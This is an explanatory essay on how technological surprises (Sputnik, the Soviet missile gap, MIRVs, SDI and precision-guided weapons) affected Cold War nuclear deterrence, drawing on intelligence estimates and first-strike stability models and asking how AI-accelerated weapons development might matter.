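# Technological surprises in weapons and their effects on deterrence, from Sputnik to AI

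## Deterrence, technological surprise and the five episodes

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through most of the Cold War, and the nuclear powers rely on it today. The threat works only while the weapons behind it can survive an attack and reach their targets, so each side watches the other for new weapons that might stop them from doing so. A technological surprise is a weapon or capability that a rival did not expect, or did not expect so soon or in such numbers.

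A technological surprise alarmed one of the superpowers five times between 1957 and 1991. The surprises were the Soviet satellite Sputnik, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, missiles with several independently aimed warheads, the American missile defence programme of the 1980s, and precision-guided conventional weapons. These episodes are newly relevant because artificial intelligence may shorten weapons development from decades to years or less.

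### Striking second

Deterrence requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack, so owning nuclear weapons is not enough. Wohlstetter (1958) argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* a year after Sputnik, when most commentators assumed that two nuclear powers could not sensibly fight. The journalist Richard Rovere had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He thought that even then only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would have to survive the attack before America could retaliate with them. He estimated that even if the bombers were dispersed to ten places and heavily sheltered, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

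Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force of this kind. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. A new weapon can make any of these harder. For example, more accurate missiles make it harder to survive the attack, and missile defences make it harder to penetrate enemy territory.

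If a force might not survive, both sides acquire a reason to fire first. The economist Thomas Schelling compared the situation to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. Schelling (1980), in the reissue of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, turned the story into a small game. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, suffering such an attack −*h*, and simultaneous attack 0. Suppose also that there is a known probability *P* that the other side will attack regardless, through error or irrationality. Then:

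- attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*;
- waiting is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*;
- attacking is therefore the better choice once *P* exceeds 1 − *h*.

When *h* is 0.5, a government can tolerate any probability below 50%. If a new weapon made surprise so effective that *h* rose to 0.9, the same formula would lower the limit to 10%, even if nobody's intentions had changed.

Schelling found that mutual fear does not feed on itself between calculating players in this game, although he had expected it to. Either one side already has enough reason to attack, or neither attacks. The spiral appears when he adds imperfect warning systems, which can miss a real attack or report a false one. A government that demands less evidence before it fires is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to act on a false alarm. If each side responds to danger by demanding less evidence, each increases the danger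 to the other.

First-strike stability is the condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. Schelling's test was whether a first strike by either side could destroy the other's ability to strike back. By that test, 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of survival. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) assessed the American and Soviet forces of their day by comparing how each side would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited and was perhaps struck. They found no undue instability, but also that the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the total numbers, so cuts alone might reduce stability.

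An example from Schelling shows how cutting missile forces on both sides could make them easier to disarm. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave the country with fewer than 100, the attacker needs a little over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. The example assumes that one attacking missile can destroy at most one target.

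The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress on missile defence, treats "first-strike stability" and "crisis stability" as synonyms. Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) usefully distinguishes them. First-strike stability depends on the technical properties of the forces, such as how hard the silos are and how accurate the missiles are. Crisis stability also depends on emotion, bad advice and miscalculation, which are harder to quantify.

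Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong reason to enlarge or rush its forces. Acton regards it as the same phenomenon as crisis stability on a longer timescale. A government that fears for its nuclear forces can use them within minutes or days, raise their alert level within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Early in 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. According to Acton, this helped prompt him to move existing missiles to Cuba.

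### Counterforce, warning and the two motives for attacking first

Counterforce means attacking the enemy's weapons, above all its nuclear forces, rather than its cities. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) openly stated the uncomfortable conclusion that a weapon that can kill civilians but cannot destroy missiles is more stabilising than a counterforce weapon, because its owner has no reason to shoot first.

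One answer to a counterforce threat is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The National Security Archive (2019), a private group that publishes declassified documents, traces the American debate over it. Radars installed in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack. Missiles launched in that time, unlike bombers, could not turn back. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought in 1970 that an enemy who could not count on catching the missiles in their silos would find an attack risky and unattractive. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected in 1979 that the sensors were not good enough and that the American missiles would strike "empty Soviet silos". That November the North American air defence command, NORAD, received a false warning of attack.

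According to a witness, Robert McNamara, defense secretary in the 1960s, said that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. The remark shows how the two kinds of stability can conflict. A government can protect a vulnerable force by firing it sooner, which endangers peace in a crisis, or by making it much larger, which may start an arms race.

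A government makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike, and a preventive attack because it expects the rival to be stronger later. American war plans included a pre-emptive option from 1960, and Acton describes Soviet planning in the 1960s as wholly pre-emptive. After hearing an estimate of 30 million American casualties from Soviet retaliation, President Kennedy said that pre-emption was "not possible for us". Pre-emption requires signs of an imminent attack, but a forecast is enough to motivate prevention, so a surprise at a test site could give a government a motive for a preventive attack years before the new weapon threatened anyone.

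### What a surprise can consist of

Governments can be wrong about whether a rival's weapon exists, when it will arrive, how many there are, and how well it works.

Ignorance of a weapon's existence is the most dramatic kind of technological surprise and probably the least common. In 1956 the British physicist Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate who had worked on military research during the war, wrote that hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. Wohlstetter pointed out two years later that such warheads were on the way, and that this secret development had invalidated Blackett's calculations. But the Pentagon study *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) found that armed forces are rarely surprised by the existence of a technology. More often, a rival uses a familiar technology in a new way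 or develops an expected one unexpectedly fast. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949, was a surprise in timing. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) notes that it came years before American intelligence had expected it and helped push the United States towards the hydrogen bomb.

Numbers and performance get less attention in the general literature. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), written for the US Army, adopts an intelligence agency's list of four types of surprise: a scientific breakthrough, the revelation of a secret advance, unexpectedly rapid progress, and a new application of existing means. The list has no separate category for quantity. Nuclear deterrence needs one, because ten missiles and a thousand missiles of the same design pose quite different threats to a bomber force. Performance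 also changes the threat. As Schelling observed, an aiming error of two or three miles matters little against a large city, but with that error an attacker may need several missiles to destroy one hardened shelter.

People also confuse the stages of a weapon's development. A demonstration shows that something can be done. A tested weapon has gone through enough trials for its makers to know its range, accuracy and reliability. A deployed force has working weapons in useful numbers, with crews, bases and communications. Only a deployed force can threaten another country's second-strike capability.

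Sputnik was a demonstration. Lehman (2016), in *“Sputnik-like” Events*, recalls that it flew on a prototype of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which has a range above 5,500 km. The prototype had a spotty test record and soon proved a poor weapon, although it later became the basis of a very successful family of space rockets. Builders' own early estimates are also unreliable. Wohlstetter's colleagues reviewed old claims for missiles and aircraft and found large errors, almost all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957.

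### The five episodes

In the table, MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, which are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was the missile defence research programme that President Reagan announced in 1983.

| Episode | Date | Alarmed party | Main fear | Kind of surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | 4 October 1957 | American public, press and Congress; US allies | Soviet missiles that could reach American cities; loss of the technological lead | Timing: the Soviet Union was first |
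| Missile gap | About 1957 to 1961 | American politicians, military and public | Enough Soviet ICBMs to destroy US bombers on the ground | Numbers |
| MIRV | 1970s | Chiefly American planners, facing large Soviet missiles | One missile could destroy several silos, rewarding whoever fired first | Performance, above all accuracy; also numbers of warheads |
| SDI | March 1983 | Soviet leaders | A shield against whatever Soviet missiles survived an American first strike | Existence: whether such a defence was possible at all |
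| Precision-guided weapons | Gulf War, 1991 | Soviet and Chinese military planners | Non-nuclear weapons could do work once thought to need nuclear ones | Performance |

The last column involves some judgement. Soviet officials had announced that they would attempt a satellite, and experts expected a launch, so Sputnik surprised mainly those who had assumed America would be first. Precision-guided weapons (non-nuclear bombs, shells or missiles steered to their targets after release) were not new in 1991 either. Air University, the US Air Force's college, counts them among the advances the United States pursued after Vietnam to keep its military lead.

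The episodes also differ in how far the weapon had been developed. The missile gap concerned missiles that Americans believed the Soviet Union had deployed or soon would. Both sides deployed MIRVs. SDI was a research programme with no weapon to deploy when Reagan announced it, and precision-guided weapons influenced opinion through their use in battle.

Missile defence and precision weapons can also work together. Acton describes a fear among America's potential adversaries that accurate conventional weapons could destroy many of their nuclear missiles before launch, leaving missile defences to intercept the rest. Even imperfect defences might be enough for that. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged that defences could stop accidental launches or a small attack by a third country without undermining first-strike stability, but that the first phase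 of the planned American deployment seemed to go beyond that level.

### The question about AI

A weapon's development cycle is the time from the start of its design to its deployment in useful numbers. What happens to deterrence if AI cuts the time for design, testing or production to a fraction of its usual length?

RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* already warned in 1959 that changes in weapons technology might remove the American deterrent. Rapid development also predates AI. After Sputnik, the US Navy put its first Polaris missile submarines on patrol in two years. Lehman estimates that a new design would have taken seven or more. Engineers cut a submarine already under construction in two and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. This speed helped deterrence because missiles at sea are hard to destroy in a first strike.

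AI might affect each part of the cycle differently. Faster design would bring new weapons sooner, and faster production would let their numbers grow between intelligence estimates. If simulation replaced many flight tests, a rival would have fewer launches from which to judge performance. Building new weapons, now the slow response on Acton's ladder, might become possible during a long crisis. But the threatened side could use the same methods to hide, harden or multiply its own forces, so a faster cycle has no single obvious effect. Much depends on whether both sides have it and whether the threat or the remedy arrives first.

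### Why several kinds of evidence

The best evidence on Sputnik is the record of warnings that reached Washington, and the best evidence on the missile gap is a comparison of intelligence estimates with later missile counts. First-strike calculations document the MIRV problem, while engineering studies and Soviet papers document the effect of SDI. The evidence on precision weapons comes from their performance in war. Wargames, formal models and studies of many cases extend the comparison beyond these five episodes.

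Each kind of evidence has a gap that another must fill. A first-strike calculation measures the incentive to attack first but doesn't account for a leader who is frightened or badly advised. Documents can show what leaders believed, but the National Security Archive describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented. The Gulf War tested precision weapons in combat, but against Iraq, which had no nuclear arms. Wargames put people under pressure but without real stakes, and the results of formal models depend on their assumptions.

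Five cases make a small sample, and historians remember these five because they caused a stir, so surprises that passed quietly are missing. Lehman notes that analysts also disagree about what counts as a "Sputnik-like" event, with candidates ranging from the Stuxnet computer attack to the Fukushima reactor accident. None of the five ended in nuclear war, which could mean that deterrence easily withstands technological shocks, or that each shock carried a modest risk of catastrophe and the superpowers were lucky five times.

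## Sputnik: what the warning record shows

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It was a 184-pound metal sphere, slightly larger than a basketball, that sent out radio beeps. In July 1955 the White House had announced plans for an American satellite as part of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Soviet Union announced similar plans soon afterwards.

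American newspapers reported Sputnik's launch as an intelligence failure. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, checked this account against declassified estimates, memoranda and briefing papers, and found that the CIA had repeatedly warned President Eisenhower and his advisers. Both authors worked for the CIA, which has an interest in that finding, but readers can check the two main estimates they cite, which have been public since the 1990s.

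### The warnings

In December 1955, American analysts judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets could have a simple satellite in orbit by 1958. A month later, the CIA's scientific intelligence office brought the date forward to late 1956 or early 1957, if Moscow spared no expense or effort. In the March 1957 estimate, analysts judged that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year and would probably make a major effort to be first.

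These forecasts were right about what the Soviets could do, but a 1958 CIA review conceded that "we had not predicted that the Soviets would launch a satellite." Another review found that the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts. Analysts had also expected the launch to come from Kapustin Yar, an established missile range, but it came from a newer site at Tyuratam.

The launch date was even harder to predict. In April 1957 the CIA detected preparations for a launch but could not tell whether the Soviets meant to test a missile or orbit a satellite. In July its director, Allen Dulles, told the Pentagon that information on the timing was "very sketchy". Four days before the launch, the agency circulated a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests. The CIA now states, in its introduction to the released documents, that its analysts reported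 in June that a launch was imminent, but the June article that Ryan and Keeley describe was more cautious. In *The President's News Conference* of 9 October, Eisenhower (1957) answered "Not imminent" when asked whether he had known that a launch was imminent.

In intelligence work, strategic warning is a forecast that something is likely within a certain period, and tactical warning is a forecast of the date. Washington had strategic warning of Sputnik and may also have had tactical warning that it didn't use. Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She said a colonel in charge of missile analysis refused to circulate the information because it came from the Soviets, and that she won a case of champagne from him when the satellite went up. But the earliest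 such report that Ryan and Keeley could find is from July and puts the launch in September or October.

### Why the United States was second

The CIA had also warned about prestige. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the director, advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years and that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally capable of launching one. He wanted the United States to go first, and warned that a Soviet satellite would seriously threaten national security if Washington failed to anticipate it and neutralise its effect. The following spring he complained that the Pentagon's progress towards a decision was "little better than glacial". Nelson Rockefeller, then a White House aide, called the competition to launch a satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

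Eisenhower chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch a satellite, although the Army's proposal, based on its existing Redstone missile, could have been ready a year earlier. Two of Vanguard's stages were still under development, but it promised a better-instrumented satellite. It was also unclassified, so scientists could share the results without exposing military technology, and it would not distract the engineers working on ballistic missiles. In September 1956, an Army rocket based on the Redstone climbed to 682 miles. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, it could have launched a satellite from that height.

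Eisenhower also wanted to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, because he expected to need them for reconnaissance. Four days after the launch, according to a NASA history, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told him that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Sputnik had crossed many borders and no government had protested.

The United States therefore came second largely because of a policy choice. How Eisenhower weighed the warnings is much less clear and cannot be settled from the files. According to the minutes of a 1956 meeting, he had never been particularly enthusiastic about the satellite programme. At the news conference he said that people had told him about the Soviet work, but he was unsure whether anyone had done so officially. Yet Dulles had briefed the National Security Council on it that January. Eisenhower's staff secretary,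 Andrew Goodpaster, recalled in 2000 that the president had been worrying about a Soviet satellite for at least three years, mainly because of what it would reveal about missiles.

The files also cannot show whether better intelligence would have changed Eisenhower's mind. Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, thought more facts would have made the warnings more persuasive. Ryan and Keeley doubt it, given how firmly Eisenhower rejected the idea of a race.

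### What the rocket proved

A satellite needs a higher speed to stay in orbit than a warhead needs to travel between continents, so a rocket that can orbit a satellite can carry at least the same weight over intercontinental range. Sputnik weighed far less than a nuclear warhead, but Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November, weighed 1,121 pounds. A rocket able to lift it needed at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles.

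Neither satellite showed that the Soviets could hit a target. Moscow had announced a successful ICBM test in August and said that the missile had landed in the target area, but Eisenhower noted that "you can make target areas the size you please". He said that without knowing the missile's accuracy, one knew nothing about its usefulness in war. The satellite launches also did not test whether a warhead could survive reentry, or show how many missiles the Soviets had or how quickly crews could fire them.

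The size of the rocket was partly a sign of weakness. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, Soviet engineers needed great power to lift anything useful because they had not yet learned to miniaturise instruments or make light alloys. Their guidance was behind that of American systems, and their warheads were still too big for the nose cone. Eisenhower's advisers did not know this in October 1957.

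### Why the reassurance failed

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota". His confidence came partly from photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, which suggested that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. He could not cite the photographs without admitting to the flights. In November Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined.

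Without that evidence, the public had only his word, and a president who had neglected the danger would have said much the same. He also weakened his own case at the same news conference by conceding that the Soviets had possibly gained a psychological advantage and saying of American missiles, "I wish we were further ahead". On 6 December, in the first attempt to launch a Vanguard satellite, the rocket exploded on live television. Lehman adds that officials made matters worse by insisting that the existing nuclear deterrent could cancel out any Soviet advance, because this invited people to ask whether it could.

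Secrecy does not fully explain the reaction to Sputnik, because some politicians had the warnings and were still alarmed, or saw an advantage in sounding alarmed. Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed of Soviet progress, yet after Sputnik he announced that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon".

### How alarmed people were

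American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Sputnik* recounts that *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky", but polls suggest that the public was calmer. International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), the record of a seminar held a year after the launch, includes a survey in which 13% of respondents thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed that America could launch its own satellite within 30 days. The seminar concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged public feeling by the newspapers.

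American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led, and presents it as a sign of alarm. The figure almost matches the 49% in the seminar's survey. The two sources differ on what this belief meant to people, most of whom evidently expected the United States to catch up.

Historians are similarly divided. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that politicians and journalists created the crisis while most Americans stayed calm. Robert Divine faults Eisenhower for failing to convince the country that all was well. Roger Launius, formerly NASA's chief historian, told Scientific American's *Sputnik Moments* that real concern began only after Sputnik 2 and the Vanguard explosion. Most of the polls in the seminar record are undated, so they may not show that change.

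The effect abroad lasted longer. *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959), an assessment by the US government's overseas information agency (USIA), described a "revolutionary revision" in foreign estimates of Soviet power. It reported that American launches had since restored some confidence, but that foreigners no longer took a wide American lead for granted and tended to equate success in space with military strength.

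### What followed

Much of what people remember as the response to Sputnik had begun before it.

| Response | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | Already a top government priority | Faster programmes, especially for intermediate-range missiles |
| Polaris submarines | In development | The Pentagon accelerated them about three months later |
| Satellites | Vanguard under way | The Army's rocket launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958 |
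| Gaither report | Study authorised in April 1957 | Delivered on 7 November 1957 |
| Military research | Mainly run by the separate services | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), February 1958 |
| Civilian space research | An older aeronautics committee | NASA, which opened on 1 October 1958 |
| Education | No comparable federal programme | National Defense Education Act, September 1958 |

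The Gaither report (Security Resources Panel, 1957) contained the most direct advice on deterrence. The study grew out of a debate about civil defence shelters, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on it. But the panel gave its highest priority to protecting and enlarging the forces that would retaliate. It found American bombers vulnerable to surprise attack and warned that Soviet ICBMs might make them almost completely vulnerable by 1959.

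The panel wanted to disperse and shelter the bombers and have them ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes. It also proposed raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600, and of intermediate-range missiles from 60 to 240. These measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Shelters and other protection for civilians would cost $25 billion more, at a time when the annual defence budget was $38 billion. In January 1958 the National Security Council decided to ask for a series of further reports.

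Wohlstetter wrote a year after Sputnik that the initial shock had led to only a slight increase in bomber and missile production. By Lehman's figures, however, the American stockpile grew from 5,543 nuclear weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Sputnik was only one cause, since the missile-gap scare and the Kennedy administration's build-up came in the same decade.

### The effect on deterrence

Sputnik did not change existing military forces. In November 1957, the Gaither panel judged that the United States could still make a decisive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but that a surprise attack by either side when tensions were low might almost completely disarm the other's long-range bomber force. First-strike stability was therefore already poor, because bombers were sitting unready on their bases.

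Sputnik changed what governments believed and what they paid for. Some of the money sped up Polaris, which improved first-strike stability, but some worsened arms-race stability, since the panel was recommending hundreds of missiles to match a Soviet force that it only expected. According to Lehman, Sputnik also made U-2 flights over Soviet missile fields more urgent. The Soviets shot down a U-2 in 1960, just before a summit on Berlin, and the summit then collapsed.

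The effect on Soviet conduct is harder to establish. Lehman suggests that new confidence may have made Moscow more willing to take risks over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962. Acton traces the Cuban deployment partly to Soviet fear of an American first strike. Both motives could have been present, but the warning record contains no evidence about either.

### Later "Sputnik moments"

Politicians and commentators now call many foreign advances "Sputnik moments." Lehman's stricter definition requires that people suddenly become aware of a large risk, immediate or inevitable, and have no adequate response available. It also requires a rival willing to exploit the event.

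In the summer of 2021 China tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket carried most of the way around the world before it glided towards a target. General Mark Milley, America's most senior military officer, called this "very close" to a Sputnik moment. Like Sputnik's launch, the test demonstrated a weapon that was not yet deployed, and the glider reportedly missed by about two dozen miles. But China's ICBMs could already reach the United States, whose missile defences were not built to stop a large Chinese attack. Beijing said it had tested a reusable spacecraft, whereas Khrushchev would have publicised the weapon. The test resembled Sputnik more in the worry it caused among specialists than in any effect on deterrence.

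In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model trained to reason through problems. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI had already released a comparable model, so the surprise was how soon and how cheaply a Chinese company had caught up. American companies also had a response available, so R1 did not meet Lehman's definition.

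R1 was also much easier to inspect than a Soviet rocket. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a warning from the AI researcher Missy Cummings that a country could fake progress in AI and lead rivals into a costly attempt to match it. DeepSeek let anyone download and test R1, so outsiders could check its performance within days. Its development cost was much harder to check, and the low reported cost was a large part of why investors had been alarmed.

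## The missile gap: intelligence estimates checked against later counts

The rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead to the United States, so American intelligence agencies had to forecast how many such missiles the Soviet Union would build. The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers in which the agencies negotiated a common text and recorded their disagreements in footnotes. Until September 1961 the forecasts were far too high. Politicians compared them with the number of missiles the United States planned to build and called the difference the missile gap.

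### The estimates and the count

Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the staff that drafted the estimates, reviewed them for the CIA in 1968. In his paper, part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), he judged the December 1957 estimate the worst. It allowed for 500 operational Soviet ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

Most of the later figures come from declassified State Department texts: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* for February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* for August 1960, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* for September 1961. The June 1961 figures and the later count come from an internal history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. From 1960 the estimators mainly counted launchers,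 because a missile without a launcher is useless in a surprise attack.

| Estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 missiles, at the latest | – | – |
| February 1960, agreed range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA director | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | about 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | about 50 | – | 200 |
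| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

The agreed range of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, because by then the Soviets had begun to deploy a better missile. In 1960 most of the agencies accepted that the Soviets had about ten missiles ready to fire. They disagreed much more about how fast that number would grow.

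The count is an American reconstruction, not a Soviet record, but other figures are close to it. Day's *Of myths and missiles* also gives four ICBMs. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former diplomat and Senate intelligence staffer, writes that there were two at the end of 1960. The difference is small compared with a forecast of 140.

### Why the estimates were too high

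The number 500 may have come from an earlier scare about bombers, as the journalist Fred Kaplan argues in a chapter that Bird and Bird include. American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in July 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They also assumed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten and that a second factory would follow. From this they projected that the Soviets would have roughly 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s, about as many as the Soviets would need according to American targeting studies.

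CIA economists then checked the tail numbers and found planes with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building planes in batches of five, so output was about half what the Air Force thought. The bomber forecast collapsed just as Sputnik was launched, and by Kaplan's account Air Force intelligence replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the figure of 500.

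Stoertz judged his former colleagues less harshly. He pointed out that the Soviets had cut back their bombers, presumably in favour of missiles, and had already made good progress with shorter-range ones. This made a large ICBM programme a reasonable guess in 1957, but it does not explain why analysts held to that guess for almost four years.

The estimates were wrong partly because the Americans could see Soviet missile tests but not Soviet missile bases. They tracked test flights by radar from Turkey, intercepted the missiles' radio signals, and photographed the test range at Tyuratam from U-2 aircraft. In a note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, wrote that the Americans had probably detected virtually every successful launch. But he described the evidence on production and deployment as "fragmentary and equivocal", and said he would have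 preferred to give no numbers but did so because the ICBM was too important to leave out.

The estimators also decided, in Stoertz's words, that a lack of firm evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". This was sensible for launch sites, because the U-2s had missed large parts of the country, but much less so for tests, which the Americans could count. By August 1958 they had detected six Soviet ICBM tests, while Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, reckoned that a missile needed at least twenty before it was ready for service. A panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met again in August 1959, the Soviets had carried out 15. The panel concluded that the programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

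The search for bases also found little. In April 1960 an interagency group finished examining about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed one, the test range itself, and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a large deployment might require up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of anything on that scale. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, although his own preferred forecast for mid-1963 was still more than twice the later count.

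Where evidence was missing, the estimators reasoned from what the Soviets ought to want. Until January 1960 they had forecast what the Soviets could build. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates then told Congress that the new figures showed what the Soviets probably would build, and senators suspected him of changing the basis of the estimates to hide the danger. But the new figures still depended heavily on a calculation of Soviet needs. In the February 1960 estimate, the estimators calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers would give Moscow a very high assurance of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in mid-1961. They thought that so large a force would require a crash programme, saw no sign of one, and settled on a smaller number that would still be enough for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack.

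This assumed that Soviet planners made the same calculations. By August 1960 the estimators admitted that small changes in the assumptions altered the answer too much for it to be a reliable guide. In a late 1961 estimate, reprinted in Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they described high-level Soviet debate as "remarkably deficient in sophisticated analysis" of first strikes, second strikes and counterforce. Soviet officers were mostly arguing about whether nuclear weapons had made mass armies obsolete. The estimators were certain that the Soviet missile forces planned in more detail than this, but they had no documents that showed it.

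The analysts' last mistake concerned the missile itself. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was powerful and reliable, and the Soviets kept testing it, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. The good test results misled the analysts because they showed how well the missile flew but very little about how hard it would be to keep hundreds ready. Each missile weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous amount of ground equipment, and used supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and develop a smaller successor. Parkinson and Potter considered ignorance of this decision the main flaw in the February 1960 estimate.

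### Interests and dissent

Several historians put more weight on self-interest. The Air Force wanted a large missile force, and its forecasts were usually the highest. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive and former Air Force officer, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, who was preparing to run for president, took the charge to Eisenhower. An interagency committee found nothing to support it and suspected that Lanphier's informants had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

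The Army and Navy produced the lowest forecasts, which were also the most accurate. Other agencies discounted them because the two services competed with the Air Force for money. Kaplan adds that the Navy's intelligence chief had already damaged his credibility by refusing for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

Self-interest explains why the forecasts differed better than it explains why they were all too high. Kaplan dates the low Army and Navy figures to February 1960, but the declassified text shows that both services accepted an estimate of about 140 launchers for mid-1961 at that time. The CIA had no missile programs of its own to promote, and its figures were also far too high.

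Government secrecy hid the agencies' disagreement from people who could have used the information. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the estimates to contractors, including RAND, the research institute where Wohlstetter worked. RAND's analysts mostly received Air Force figures instead. According to Kaplan, they tested their conclusions about bomber vulnerability against attacks by 150 or 250 missiles and considered this cautious, unaware that some agencies forecast only 50.

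### How the gap closed

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960 as it flew to photograph suspected ICBM bases at Plesetsk and Yurya. Eisenhower ended the flights, which he had already suspended once for sixteen months. In October the CIA's missile task force reported that it could not foresee a major breakthrough.

Corona, the first American reconnaissance satellite, succeeded in August 1960 on its fourteenth attempt. That one mission brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights, and a December mission photographed an ICBM site. Corona's pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but they covered far more ground, which mattered because the Americans were trying to prove that no large missile force existed anywhere in the Soviet Union.

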